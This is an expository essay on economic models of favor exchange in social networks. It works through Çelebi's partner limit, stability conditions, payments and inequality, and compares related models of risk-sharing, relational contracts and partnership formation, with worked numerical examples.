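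In Çelebi's model, at most one person needs a favor in a period, so Bob never has to choose between helping Alice and helping someone else. Çelebi writes that this limit does not affect his results. The payoff formula would indeed stay the same if Bob could help several people in the same period, each at a cost of c. But a neighbor can usually babysit for only one family on a given evening. Suppose that Bob has ten partners who each have ten partners, and that each person independently needs a sitter with probability 0.15 in the same week. In a week when he is free, Bob would get an average of about half a request from the nine partners other than Alice, so he might well already be sitting for someone else when she asks. Well-connected partners are therefore most attractive for favors that take little time, such as advice or a small loan from someone with cash to spare. For favors that take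 a whole evening or that everyone needs at the same time, Calvó-Armengol's conclusion may be closer to the truth.

Before Çelebi, an extension with unequal payoffs in a 2010 draft of *Social Capital and Social Quilts* let the chance that a person asks a given partner for help depend on how many partners that person has. Çelebi adds a reason for this dependence. People with more partners are more likely to find someone free, but they spread their requests over more people, and the formula follows from those two facts. He also applies it to bilateral enforcement, which Jackson and colleagues had set aside.

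### Links that help people outside the pair

A new link is worth more to the whole group than to the pair it connects, because the pair's existing partners then have fewer favors to do. Every favor received is also a favor given, so everyone's payoffs per period add up to α(v − c) times the sum of their chances of finding help. A new link raises that chance for two people and lowers it for nobody, so it increases the total as long as people grant the favors.

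The pair may still be better off without their link. Suppose v = 3, c = 1, α = 0.15 and p = 0.25, and everyone has eight partners. Each of Alice's links brings her help worth 0.0150 per period and costs her 0.0169. She would gain about 0.002 per period by dropping one, and so would the partner she dropped. But both would ask their seven remaining partners for help more often, and the people at the other end of those fourteen links would bear about 0.024 more in total costs per period, so the group as a whole would lose about 0.020.

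When favors are substitutable, people can end up with fewer partners than is good for the group. Each person's payoff would be 0.270 per period if everyone had eight partners, compared with 0.260 if everyone had seven. But Alice can drop a link at the start of any period, and with eight partners she would do so even if nobody had asked her for anything. In Calvó-Armengol's model of job contacts, people can instead end up with too many contacts, because two people who become friends take vacancies away from each other's existing friends.

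## How many partners a person can keep

When Bob asks Alice for a favor, she compares what she would give up to do it with what she would lose if he stopped helping her. She would make the same comparison if they were a single pair, but when favors are substitutable, the value of their link is given by the payoff formula and depends on how many partners each of them has.

### The test for a link

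Suppose Alice has m partners, including Bob, and Bob has n, including Alice. If they part, she loses his help on the days when he would have been the only one free, and she no longer does favors for him. Discounted over all future periods, the link is worth

L(m, n) = [δα/(1 − δ)] × [vp(1 − p)^(m − 1) − c(1 − (1 − p)^n)/n]

to her and L(n, m) to him. The link is sustainable if both values are at least c − γ. If neither has another partner, m and n are both 1, and the test becomes the pair inequality with a contact rate of αp.

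Çelebi's main worked example uses v = 7, c = 1, α = 0.15, p = 0.25, δ = 0.99 and γ = 0. With these values, if Alice has five partners and Bob has only her, their link is worth 4.5 to her and 23.7 to him. Both amounts are well above the cost of a favor, so the link lasts. But Alice has much less to lose, and in general a link fails first on the side of the person with more partners.

Çelebi proves (Proposition 3) that a network is stable exactly when every link in it is sustainable. Stability requires sustainable links because if Alice's link with Bob is worth less than c − γ to her, she gains by refusing his first request. The worst he can do is end the link, and her other partners carry on as before. To prove the converse, Çelebi has to rule out the possibility that Alice gains by refusing Bob today, Carol next month and someone else after that, even if no single refusal would benefit her.

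When favors are substitutable, each partner Alice loses makes the others more valuable to her. Suppose everyone has nine partners. Each link is then worth 1.08 to Alice, just enough for her to grant a favor that costs 1. If she refused Bob, each of her eight remaining links would be worth 1.94, and after a second refusal each of the remaining seven would be worth 3.10. So a link that is worth enough for Alice to grant the favor when she has all her partners is still worth enough after she has lost some of them.

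This reasoning would fail for help that takes two people. If Alice can move her piano only when Bob and Carol both come, Carol's help is useless to her without Bob's. Each link might then pass the test on its own, even though Alice would do better to refuse them both.

### Why there is a limit

For a given number of partners, Alice's links are worth most when her partners have many partners themselves and so rarely need her. To find the largest number she can keep, suppose first that she has n partners who each have n partners. Setting m equal to n in the test and multiplying by 1 − δ gives

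δαvp(1 − p)^(n − 1) − δαc(1 − (1 − p)^n)/n ≥ (1 − δ)(c − γ).

The first term is the future help Alice would lose from one partner, and the second is the future cost of helping that partner. The right side is what she saves by refusing today. The table shows this calculation for the example, with every amount discounted over all future periods and rounded.

| Partners each person has | Help lost with one partner | Cost of helping that partner | Value of the link | Needs that go unmet |
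|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.99 | 3.71 | 22.28 | 75% |
| 3 | 14.62 | 2.86 | 11.76 | 42% |
| 5 | 8.22 | 2.27 | 5.96 | 24% |
| 7 | 4.63 | 1.84 | 2.79 | 13% |
| 9 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.08 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.40 | 0.55 | 5.6% |
| 11 | 1.46 | 1.29 | 0.17 | 4.2% |
| 12 | 1.10 | 1.20 | −0.10 | 3.2% |

A favor costs 1, so each person can have at most nine partners (the partner limit, B*). When everyone has nine, nobody is free to help in 7.5 percent of the cases where someone needs a favor.

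The table covers only networks in which everyone has the same number of partners. In the example, Alice could not keep a tenth partner even by choosing someone with more partners than she has. She would grant favors to someone with 16 or more partners, because such a person would seldom ask her. But that person would not grant favors to her, because to someone with 16 partners, the future help of any one of them is worth only 0.35, which is less than the cost of a single favor.

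Çelebi's Theorem 1 extends this argument to every network. If anyone has more than B* partners, then the person with the most partners has some number k above B*. None of this person's partners has more than k, so each of them asks for help at least as often as they would if everyone had k partners. The links are therefore worth no more to this person than they would be in that case, which is too little to justify doing a favor. This person refuses, so the network is not stable.

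In the 2023 version of the paper, Çelebi includes the converse in the theorem, that a network in which everyone has exactly B* partners is stable. Such a network also gives everyone the highest payoff possible in a stable network. It needs at least B* + 1 people and, if B* is odd, an even number of them. Each link has two ends, so eleven people, for example, cannot have nine partners each.

If everyone granted every favor, people would be better off with ten or eleven partners each than with nine. But although a link would still be worth something to both sides, it wouldn't be worth enough to make someone do a favor today. With twelve partners each, a link would have negative value, and people would drop it at the start of a period even if nobody had asked them for a favor.

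### Why losing only one partner matters

Alice's nine links are worth a total of 82.4 to her, an average of about 9.2 each. But the number of partners she can keep is limited, because if she refuses Bob, she loses only his link, and her other eight partners can replace most of what he did for her.

Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, study informal insurance groups in which each member has a high or low income in every period, and those with high incomes pay something to those with low incomes. Here too, the gains from adding members diminish as the group grows. But unlike in bilateral favor exchange, a member who refuses to pay loses the insurance of the whole group. If people can only leave one at a time, then whenever a group of some size can sustain any sharing, every larger group can too.

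Genicot and Ray find that group size is limited when several members can leave together and keep insuring one another. A subgroup large enough to spread most of its risk loses little by leaving, much like Alice when she refuses Bob and still has eight partners. In a numerical example with a community of ten, no group larger than three is stable. Members of a group of three get 38 percent of the gain from full sharing among all ten, whereas the whole community could reach 85 percent if people could leave only individually.

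A partner limit also appears in trade. *Networked Markets and Relational Contracts* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2017) models buyers who each need one supplier in every period and suppliers who are each free only some of the time. A supplier who gets an order can cheat and keep the whole value of the trade, and the buyer can respond only by ordering no more from that supplier. A supplier therefore stays honest only if it expects enough future orders. Each additional regular supplier reduces the orders that the others can expect, which limits how many a buyer can keep.

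The suppliers in this model care about how often they get an order, while Alice cares about how often Bob is the only one who can help her. Both happen less often as the number of partners grows, but the occasions when only Bob can help decline much faster. Other things equal, a buyer should therefore be able to keep more suppliers than a neighbor can keep partners in favor exchange.

### Patience, value, cost and penalties

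B*, the number of partners a person can keep, rises with δ, v and γ and falls with c (Çelebi, Proposition 4). Because B* is a whole number, a small change in any of these may leave B* the same.

Greater patience (a higher δ) raises the limit on partners a lot at first, then hardly at all. With the example's other values unchanged, the limit is 0 at δ = 0.80, 3 at 0.90, 5 at 0.95, 7 at 0.98, 9 at 0.99, 10 at 0.995 and 11 at 0.999. It never reaches 12, however patient people are. With fixed-rate favors, by contrast, a tiny increase in δ could take a group from no links to all possible ones.

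The ceiling of 11 partners holds however patient people are, because with twelve partners each link brings a net loss. When two people have equally many partners, each does as many favors for the other as they receive. Alice loses c on each favor she does for Bob, but gains v from a favor he does for her only if nobody else could have done it. The link therefore benefits her only if Bob was the only one free for more than c/v of his favors. In the example, c/v is 14.3 percent. Bob is the only one free for 16.2 percent of his favors when everyone has eleven partners and 13.1 percent when everyone has twelve.

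The same ceiling applies to outside penalties. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 raises the limit from 9 partners to 10, and a penalty of 0.9 raises it to 11. A court can punish Alice for refusing Bob's request, but in the model she can avoid both the request and the penalty by dropping him beforehand, as she would if she had twelve partners.

Penalties can raise the limit far more when a partner is worth about as much as a favor costs. In a second example from Çelebi, a favor costs 1.5 and is worth 5.3, and refusing one brings a penalty of 1. The need rate is 0.1, availability is 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.95. A person can keep up to four partners with the penalty but none without it, because even an only partner would then be worth 1.44, slightly less than a favor costs. A court that imposed this penalty could not enforce a single favor by itself, since the penalty is only two-thirds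 of the cost of a favor.

Raising the value of a favor, v, has no such ceiling, but it increases the limit slowly. In the main example, doubling v from 7 to 14 raises the limit from 9 to 11, and doubling v again raises the limit to 14. Each additional partner is only three-quarters as likely as the one before to be the only one free, so v must grow by about a third to support each one. When γ is zero, only the ratio of v to the cost c matters, so halving c has the same effect as doubling v.

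A higher need rate α, which Proposition 4 leaves out, never lowers the limit. The limit depends on α and δ only through the product αδ/(1 − δ), so needing help more often has the same effect as being more patient. Doubling α from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the limit from 9 to 10, and halving it to 0.075 lowers the limit to 7. Genicot and Ray, by contrast, show that a greater need for insurance can break up a stable group, because it also increases the viability of smaller groups that might leave.

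### When partners are rarely free, or nearly always free

Proposition 4 also leaves out availability. As availability increases, the limit first rises and then falls. The table changes only p and keeps the example's other values.

| Availability (p) | Partner limit (B*) | Needs met when everyone is at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.015 | 18 | 24% |
| 0.03 | 29 | 59% |
| 0.10 | 18 | 85% |
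| 0.25 | 9 | 92% |
| 0.50 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 99% |

If people are free only 1 percent of the time, Bob is worth 0.89 to Alice even if she has no other partners. He can help so seldom that she would rather lose him than do him one favor, so the limit on partners is 0. Once availability passes about 1.12 percent, she would do him a favor to keep him. The limit then rises quickly, to 6 at 1.2 percent and to a peak of 29 at 3 percent, because partners who are so rarely free can seldom replace each other.

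Beyond that point, each added partner makes the others easier to replace, so Alice loses less by falling out with any one of them. If people are free 99 percent of the time, a second partner would be the only one free on about 1 day in 100. In return, Alice would have to meet about half of that partner's needs, so she is better off with one partner.

Intermittent availability can either prevent favor exchange or spread it over many people. Two neighborhoods could both have a limit of 18 partners, one because people are free 1.5 percent of the time and the other because they are free 10 percent of the time. People would find help for 24 percent of their needs in the first neighborhood and 85 percent in the second. Someone may have many partners simply because each one is often unavailable.

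Greater availability can leave people with less help. When p rises from 0.91 to 0.92, the limit falls from two partners to one. Two partners who are each free 91 percent of the time cover 99 percent of Alice's needs, while one partner who is free 92 percent of the time covers 92 percent. She would want to keep the second partner if both could commit to helping, but each of them would now have too little to lose by refusing.

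### Staying under the limit is not enough

A network can fail even if nobody has more than B* partners. In the example, a person with nine partners cannot keep a partner who has eight. The eight-partner person asks for help slightly more often than a nine-partner person would, which lowers the value of the link from 1.08 to 0.93, less than a favor costs.

The requirement loosens quickly for people with fewer partners:

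| Alice's partners | Fewest partners that each of them must have |
|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 1 |
| 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 9 |

In this example, someone with nine partners can therefore exchange favors only with others who have nine. The same is true of each of those partners, so if Alice has nine partners, everyone she can reach through a chain of links must also have exactly nine. Someone with six partners can exchange favors with anyone who has six or fewer, and with some people who have more.

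Çelebi makes the same general point in a footnote but wrongly says that two people with eight and five partners cannot keep their link in this example. The link is worth 1.20 to the person with eight, so they can keep it. If the other person had four partners, the link would be worth only 0.93 to the person with eight and would fail. The mistake may come from the worked example, which counts each person's partners before the new link forms. There, 8 and 4 describe two people who would have nine and five partners after linking, and their link would fail.

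### Checking the proof

Çelebi explains Theorem 1 by saying that the left side of the condition for n partners falls strictly as n grows and converges to zero. It does converge to zero, but it does not keep falling. In the example, the value of a link is negative at twelve partners, reaches its lowest point of −0.63 at nineteen, and then rises to −0.49 at thirty and −0.15 at a hundred. A rising value could in principle exceed the cost of a favor again, and a person might then be able to keep nine partners or fifty, but not twenty.

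This cannot happen. When everyone has n partners, Alice's gain from Bob per period is the number of favors he does for her multiplied by a margin. The margin is v times the share of those favors that nobody else could have done, minus c. Both the number of favors and the share fall as n grows. While the margin is positive, each additional partner therefore lowers the gain, and once the margin turns negative, it stays negative as n grows further. The gain later climbs toward zero only because people with very many partners rarely deal with any one of them, so each bad link does little harm.

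The formal proof in Çelebi's appendix takes another route. It solves the condition for the highest cost at which people can have n partners each. With no outside penalty, this cost is

c(n) = δαvp(1 − p)^(n − 1) / [1 − δ + δα(1 − (1 − p)^n)/n].

c(n) always falls as n rises, because each additional partner multiplies the numerator by 1 − p while the denominator shrinks by a smaller proportion. In the example, each person could keep one partner if a favor cost at most 5.51, five if it cost at most 2.52, nine if at most 1.03 and ten if at most 0.81. A favor in the example costs 1, so the limit is again nine.

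With an outside penalty, the appendix adds γ to this fraction, but it should add (1 − δ)γ to the numerator. For Çelebi's second set of values, the appendix formula would allow six partners, while the condition and the accompanying graph allow four. The theorem still holds because the argument from the margin applies to any penalty smaller than c. A CV from October 2024 still lists the paper under unpublished research (Çelebi 2024).

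The proof of Proposition 3 depends on people not seeing when a partner loses another partner. Suppose everyone has nine partners and Alice refuses Bob. Alice now has eight, and she will turn to Carol for 11.2 percent of her needs instead of 10.3 percent. The link with Alice is then worth only 0.93 to Carol, who would refuse Alice's next request if she knew. In the model, Carol still believes that Alice has nine partners. If Carol could find out, Alice would have even more reason not to refuse Bob, but enforcement would no longer be bilateral, because Carol's conduct would depend on how Alice had treated someone else.

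### More than one request at a time

The example breaks the model's rule that at most one person needs a favor in each period. With a need rate of 0.15, the rule allows at most six people, because their chances of being the one in need cannot add up to more than 1. Having nine partners requires a group of at least ten, and Çelebi applies the example to 22 people.

Dividing each period into ten, as with fixed-rate favors, leaves the limit at nine partners and allows a group of up to 66 people. A group of 1,000 would need periods at least 150 times shorter than the original. A short enough period exists for any given population size, but no single period works for every size, so Çelebi's results for a population that grows without end make sense only if the periods keep getting shorter as it grows.

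Another solution is to let several people need favors at once. Bob and Carol might then both ask Alice on the same evening. If she refused both, she would save 2 but lose one link worth 1.08 and another worth 1.94, since Carol's help matters more once Bob's is gone. Refusing two people at once is thus even less attractive than refusing one, and Proposition 3 still holds.

However, Alice must be able to help both of them at the ordinary cost. Elliott and colleagues assume something similar in their model of trade, where a supplier can serve any number of buyers at once, but the assumption is doubtful for babysitting. If everyone has nine partners and a second favor on the same evening costs Alice more than 1.08, she will turn it down. If she can only be in one place, the chance that a partner is free will also be lower than p. In the example, lower availability would probably raise the limit,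 since partners who are often busy are harder to replace.

### Different people, different favors

So far, everyone has been equally good at every favor. In Proposition 10, Çelebi allows several kinds of favor and lets people differ in which ones they can do. The only restriction is that a person's chance of being able to do a given kind of favor is either zero or at least some minimum.

The number of partners Alice can keep is still limited. If Bob is worth keeping, he must be able to do at least one kind of favor that few of her other partners can do. How few depends on v, c, α, δ and the minimum availability, but not on population size. Alice can have only a few such partners for each kind of favor, so her total number of partners is at most the number of kinds multiplied by a constant. This bound is loose because the proof ignores the cost of returning favors and allows for the possibility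 that Bob is always free. In the main example, which has one kind of favor, the same argument gives a bound of 17 partners, while the exact limit is nine.

The bound grows in proportion to the number of kinds, but the number of partners people can keep does not. Suppose that everyone specializes in one kind of favor, needs each kind equally often, and has the same number of partners for each kind. The total need rate stays at 0.15, and the other values are those of the main example.

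| Kinds of favor | Partners for each kind | Partners in total | Needs met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 92% |
| 2 | 7 | 14 | 87% |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 82% |
| 10 | 3 | 30 | 58% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When favors come in more kinds, Alice can keep more partners in total, because a babysitter cannot stand in for a plumber. But she needs each partner less often, and she can keep fewer for any one kind. At 20 kinds, she has one partner for each and finds help for only a quarter of her needs. At 23 kinds, keeping even the only plumber she knows is worth less to her than the effort of doing a favor. The same dilution stopped a group of specialists from growing beyond 22 when favors were fixed-rate.

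## Which networks form, and what happens when a lost partner can be replaced

The partner limit is an upper bound, and many networks in which people have fewer partners are also stable. Even the empty network, in which nobody helps anybody, is stable, because people without partners have no favor to refuse and no link to drop. In the main example, though, any two people in it would gain by starting to help each other, because their link would be worth 22.3 to each of them and a favor costs only 1. To predict how many partners people will have, we need to let them look for new ones.

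### Letting people form links

Çelebi calls a stable network strongly stable if no two people in it can gain by forming a new sustainable link, even if they drop old partners at the same time. The pair gains if one of them ends up better off and the other no worse off.

The new link must be sustainable because otherwise people could count on promises that wouldn't be kept. When everyone in the example has nine partners, two people who don't yet help each other would both like a tenth, but each would refuse the other's first request.

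According to Çelebi's Theorem 2, a network in which everyone has exactly B* partners is strongly stable. Nobody can keep one more partner, and nobody gains by swapping one partner for another, because everyone has the same number of partners. By the same theorem, at most k + 1 people can have exactly k partners, for any k below B*.

If two people with k partners each don't already help each other, they can form a link. Each will then have k + 1 partners, which is still within the limit, so the link is sustainable and both gain. In a strongly stable network, all the people with exactly k partners must therefore already help one another. There can be at most k + 1 of them, because in a group of k + 2 each person would have at least k + 1 partners.

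Adding up these maximums for every k from 0 to B* − 1 gives a limit of B*(B* + 1)/2 people with fewer than B* partners, or 45 in the example. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the population, so in a large society nearly everyone has B* partners. In a town of 1,000, at least 955 people would have nine.

In the example, the exact maximum number of people below the limit is lower than 45. Any two people with four to seven partners gain by linking, so everyone in that range must help one another, and there can be at most eight of them. By the same reasoning, at most four people can have three partners or fewer. Nobody can have exactly eight partners if someone else has nine, because the person with nine could swap one partner for the person with eight and lose nothing. A society of more than 21 people can therefore have at most 12 below the limit.

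### Three separate groups

In an example from Çelebi, exactly 12 of 22 people are below the limit. The society consists of separate groups of ten, eight and four, and everyone helps everyone else in their group, so each person has nine, seven or three partners. All 22 have the same needs, costs and patience, but their average payoffs per period are 0.83, 0.78 and 0.52, respectively.

Suppose Frank, from the group of four, wants to exchange favors with Helen, from the group of eight. With the new link, he would have four partners and she would have eight. The link would be worth 9.3 to Frank but only 0.93 to Helen, so she would refuse his first request.

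Helen turns Frank down because he would ask her too often. Whenever he needed a favor, he would call on her with probability 0.171, compared with 0.112 for someone with eight partners. A link with that person would be worth 1.80 to her. Frank can't gain partners because he has too few to be an acceptable partner himself.

When Çelebi checks this link, he counts one partner too many each for Helen and Frank, and the same mistake may explain the error in his footnote. His count makes the link worth 0.34 to Helen, but the correct value is 0.93. Both values are less than the cost of a favor, which is 1, so his conclusion holds, but only narrowly. Helen and Frank could keep their link if a favor cost 0.98, or if Frank's group had five members instead of four.

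The separation also depends on letting only two people act at a time. If Frank could link with Helen and another member of her group at once, he would have five partners. Each of the two links would then be worth 1.20 to the person from the larger group, so all three would gain. Çelebi adapts strong stability from a 2005 definition by Jackson and van den Nouweland. His example would fail their stricter version, which lets groups of any size rearrange their links. So poorly connected people remain so only if nobody can introduce them to several people at once.

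### What payments change

Frank might also offer Helen money. In an extension of the model, Çelebi lets some people pay for the favors they receive. He assumes that the payment and the favor happen at the same time, and that either person can cheat. The person asked may take the money without doing the favor, or the person asking may accept the favor without paying. This fits a business that pays for work whose quality no court can check. To prevent cheating, the relationship's future value to each person must still be at least the favor's cost or the payment, whichever is larger for that person, minus any outside penalty.

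A payment from Frank of about 0.03 per favor, or 3 percent of what the favor costs Helen, would be enough to make their link sustainable for her. With a larger payment, he could even join the group of ten. A member of that group would have to replace a partner who has nine partners with Frank, who would have four and would ask for favors more often. If Frank paid about 0.40 per favor, that member would be just as well off as before, and the link would still be worth 8.4 to Frank.

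Çelebi's Proposition 5 generalizes this. If at least B* people can pay, then in a strongly stable network all of them have exactly B* partners. In the proof, someone with fewer than B* partners approaches two people who help each other and offers each just enough to take her in place of the other. On average, the two offers cost her as much as a link with someone who has as many partners as she would then have. Below B*, such a link is worth having, so at least one offer is worth making.

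Payments do not raise the limit, because whatever one partner gains from a payment, the other loses. Someone could have more than B* partners if those partners paid enough, but Çelebi shows that two of them would do better to leave and help each other without paying anyone. If everyone can pay, everyone ends up with B* partners, and nobody needs to pay any longer because nobody asks more often than anyone else.

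### When some people can help more cheaply

So far, people have fallen below the limit only through bad luck. Çelebi also lets people differ in how burdensome they find doing favors, how much they value receiving them and how patient they are. He ranks people by what the partner limit would be if everyone in society were like them. In a large, strongly stable network, nearly everyone reaches their own limit, and nearly everyone's partners share their rank (Proposition 6).

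Çelebi's numerical example has δ = 0.95, α = 0.1, p = 0.1, v = 9 and γ = 0. If a favor costs everyone 1.3, people can keep two partners each. Now suppose the cost falls to 1 for some people, whom he calls the rich. The rich can also make payments, and they can now keep four partners each. In every strongly stable network, each rich person has four partners, all rich, and each poor person has at most two, all poor. Çelebi designed this case to explain how networks changed in post-Soviet countries as inequality grew.

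When a favor costs the rich more than about 1.18, they can keep only two partners, like the poor, and the two groups may mix freely. As soon as the cost falls below that level, the rich can keep a third partner, and all links between the groups disappear.

A link between a rich person with four partners and a poor person with two is worth 1.07 to the rich person and 1.33 to the poor one, enough for both to grant favors. Such links still end because two rich people who each have a poor partner can do slightly better by dropping them and helping each other. Each one's new partner asks for a favor with probability 0.0086 per period, compared with 0.0095 for the old one. Over all future periods, this saves each rich person about 0.017, less than 2 percent of the cost of one favor. Even slight affection for an old friend, or slight trouble finding a new one, could outweigh this gain.

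Çelebi divides the resulting difference in payoffs into three parts. The rich pay less for each favor they do. They also have more partners, so they find help more often, though they do favors for the extra partners in return. And their partners have more partners of their own, so each of them asks less often. Çelebi derives the formula for the case in which the rich can keep one more partner than the poor, but we can apply the same division to two and four partners:

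| Source of the difference | Payoff per period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost of each favor | 0.005 | 4% |
| More partners | 0.121 | 94% |
| Partners who ask less often | 0.002 | 2% |
| Total | 0.129 | 100% |

A rich person's payoff is 0.275 per period, 88 percent higher than a poor person's 0.146, although favors cost the rich only 23 percent less. The payoff gap is almost entirely due to the rich being able to keep more partners. Çelebi counts this difference in partners as a social cause of inequality, although it exists only because favors cost the rich less.

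Separation from the rich accounts for very little of the difference. Even if all their partners were rich, the poor could keep only two, and they would save only the 0.002 in the third row. Separation could matter more if the rich could also do more valuable favors. In an appendix, Çelebi shows that the rich would then deal only with one another, even if both groups could keep the same number of partners.

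### If a cheater can find someone new

Strong stability lets people form links whenever both would gain, but bilateral enforcement depends on people being unable to replace a lost partner. If Tom could refuse Ruth a favor on Tuesday and start exchanging favors with another neighbor on Wednesday, he would lose almost nothing.

We can add replacement to the pair inequality. Suppose that someone who has lost a partner finds an equally good one with chance s in each period. Tom then loses Ruth's help only until he finds a replacement, so he grants her request if

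c − γ ≤ δr(v − c)/(1 − δ(1 − s)).

When s = 0, this is the original inequality. A positive s has the same effect as a chance that the relationship will end anyway, because Tom has nothing more to lose once he has replaced Ruth. With v = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.95, r = 0.0375 and no outside penalty, he grants the favor only if finding a new partner would take at least 45 periods on average. If it would take ten, he would lose only 0.49 by refusing her, which is less than c.

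With substitutable favors, people with more partners can tolerate less replacement of lost partners, because each link is already worth less to them. The next table uses the main example and assumes that everyone, including any new partner, has the same number of partners.

| Partners each person has | Value of a link if a lost partner is never replaced | Shortest average search that still deters refusal |
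|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.28 | 5 periods |
| 3 | 11.76 | 9 periods |
| 5 | 5.96 | 20 periods |
| 7 | 2.79 | 55 periods |
| 8 | 1.80 | 124 periods |
| 9 | 1.08 | 1,310 periods |

If people could replace a lost partner in 60 periods on average, they could keep seven partners instead of nine. The limit of nine therefore holds only if replacement is almost impossible.

### Slow and costly beginnings

Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, restate and extend their 1996 model, in which anyone who leaves a partner can find another right away, and the new partner knows nothing about what happened before. If every relationship offered its full benefits from the first day, people would cheat, leave and start again. Cooperation can last only if people lose something by starting again, so Ghosh and Ray look at relationships that start small and grow. The only punishment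 for cheating is having to start small again with a new partner.

We can represent a slow start as a loss F that each person takes at the beginning of a new relationship. With the numbers from the pair example, an established link is worth 1.5 to Tom at the start of a period. If he refuses Ruth today, he saves 1 and loses F tomorrow when he starts a link with someone else. He will grant the favor if F is at least 1.05, and he will be willing to start new relationships if F is no more than 1.5. So the smallest F that prevents cheating is 70 percent of what an established link is worth.

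Two people who have just met would like to skip the slow start. Suppose Tom and a new neighbor agree to help each other fully from the first day. They can trust each other, because whoever cheats will have to go through a slow start with somebody else. But every other new pair could reason the same way. If they all skipped the slow start, a cheater would lose nothing by having to find a new partner, and nobody could trust a new partner.

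*The formation of cooperative relationships* (Kranton 1996) analyzes the same problem. In its model, new partners accept a "bond" in the form of lower payoffs at the start, and they no longer want to waive it if they are uncertain enough about how much the other person values the future. Ghosh and Ray likewise assume that some people are short-sighted and always cheat. A careful person then has their own reason to start small with a stranger. Ghosh and Ray mention lenders who give new clients a small "testing loan". Similarly, Tom might ask a new neighbor to take in a parcel before he asks for an evening of babysitting.

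These precautions protect Tom from cheats and also discourage him from cheating and starting again. So if people know that some of them are unreliable, the others may find it easier to cooperate. Ghosh and Ray find that when there are enough short-sighted people for such an arrangement to exist, the best way for each pair to start is also consistent with the best arrangement for the whole society.

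In both models, people have only one partner at a time. Lucier, Rogers and Immorlica (2013), in *Cooperation in Anonymous Dynamic Social Networks*, see no natural way to extend slow beginnings to people who form new relationships while keeping old ones. In their model, people treat all their partners the same way in each period. This problem seems less serious under bilateral enforcement, where Tom can be cautious with a new neighbor and go on helping Ruth as usual. But slow beginnings would leave little reason to seek a ninth partner in the main example. The link to a ninth partner is worth 1.09 at the start of a period, and a slow beginning would have to give up at least 1.01 of that to prevent cheating.

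### Exclusive partnerships

People may also find it hard to replace a partner because everyone else already has one. *Efficient partnership formation in networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Manea, 2019) studies a society in which each person can have only one partner, and partnerships are permanent. The model starts with a network of acquaintances who might become partners. In each period, one of the n people, chosen at random, needs a favor. If that person has no partner, they ask their acquaintances one by one in random order. When an acquaintance agrees, the two become partners and leave the network. Each refusal breaks the link between the two people, and if every acquaintance refuses, the person who asked remains alone permanently.

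The model assumes that partners grant each other's requests. Each is worth V = (v − c)/(n(1 − δ)) to the other, and nobody will do the first favor unless c ≤ δV. This is the pair inequality with a contact rate of 1/n and no outside penalty. If it holds, partners also have good reason to grant later favors, because neither has anyone else to turn to.

But people still hesitate to do the first favor. They would rather wait until they need one themselves, because then the other person has to go first. By waiting, they risk ending up with no partner.

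Suppose Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan live in a row and know only their immediate neighbors. A favor lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2, the discount factor is 0.88, and Ann asks Ben for help. If he agrees, he loses 1 and gains a partnership worth 1.83, a net gain of 0.83. If he refuses, he may become Cleo's partner, but she might choose Dan. If Ben is the next to need a favor, Cleo will turn him down, because she can count on Dan. Refusing Ann is worth only 0.63 to Ben, so he helps her, and Cleo and Dan become partners later.

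Now suppose that all four know one another. If everyone refuses Ann, the next of the other three to need a favor will get no help either, and the last two will become partners. Ben has a two-thirds chance of being one of them, and refusing Ann is now worth 1.03 to him. He and the others therefore refuse, and only one partnership forms instead of two. People need more patience to help in this case because the additional acquaintances make it safer to refuse. With these costs and benefits, everyone finds a partner if the discount factor is above 0.906, compared with 0.854 in the row.

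If people are patient enough, however, as many partnerships form as the network allows, whatever its shape (Theorem 1). Bloch and colleagues call a person essential if that many partnerships cannot form without them. In a row of three, only the person in the middle is essential. Essential people always find a partner, while each of the others stays alone with probability at least 1/n. A patient person does the first favor only when refusing would put them at risk of being left alone. Bloch and colleagues prove that people who follow this rule never miss a chance to form another partnership.

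This result arises partly because doing the first favor leaves the giver worse off at first. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloch, Dutta and Manea (2018) also consider favors that benefit the giver immediately, so everyone accepts the first request they get. In the row of four, Ben may then become Cleo's partner, leaving Ann and Dan without partners.

The result also requires that a refusal end the link permanently. If acquaintances can ask again in a later period, some people can always refuse because they expect the others to give in. Bloch and colleagues construct such an equilibrium for four people, three of whom all know one another, while the fourth knows only one of the three. With probability 2/9, two people become partners and leave the other two, who don't know each other, alone, however patient everyone is. A small chance that a link survives a refusal does not cause this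 problem.

### Whether full circles keep cheaters out

In Çelebi's model, people can have several partners, but only up to a limit. If everyone has nine partners and Alice refuses Bob, she will have trouble replacing him, because nobody else can keep a tenth partner. The limit might therefore help enforce the favors on which it depends. Çelebi does not discuss this possibility, and the argument below is an inference from his example, not a published result.

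In Lucier and colleagues' model, people can look for replacements immediately, and new partners know nothing about their past. But each person can start only a fixed number of links, so any others have to come from people who approach them. Cooperators build up a large circle of partners over time, while cheats keep losing theirs. When too many of the people looking for partners are cheats, cooperators accept only some of the offers they get. This selectiveness leaves everyone worse off, but it can reduce the gains from cheating more than the gains from cooperating.

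In Çelebi's example, suppose Alice asks Dan, who already has nine partners, to exchange favors with her. If he kept all nine, the link with Alice would be worth 0.43 to him, less than the cost of a favor, so he could not be trusted to help her. He could instead replace Erin, who has nine partners, with Alice. Alice has eight partners left and would have nine with Dan, so she would ask him for help as often as Erin does, and he would neither gain nor lose by the swap. If changing partners takes any effort, or if he feels any loyalty to Erin, he will say no.

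Bob, whom Alice has just refused, is then the only person with room for her. Both have eight partners and would gain by restoring their link. But he has good reason to turn her down unless she makes up for the refusal.

This protection weakens once other people also lose partners. Every link that ends leaves two people with room for someone new. If Carol has just refused Greg, Alice can partner with Greg and Carol with Bob, because under bilateral enforcement nobody asks how a new partner treated the last one. People who move away or die also leave openings. With nine partners each, refusing a favor is worthwhile if finding a replacement takes less than 1,310 periods, so even a few openings could remove the protection.

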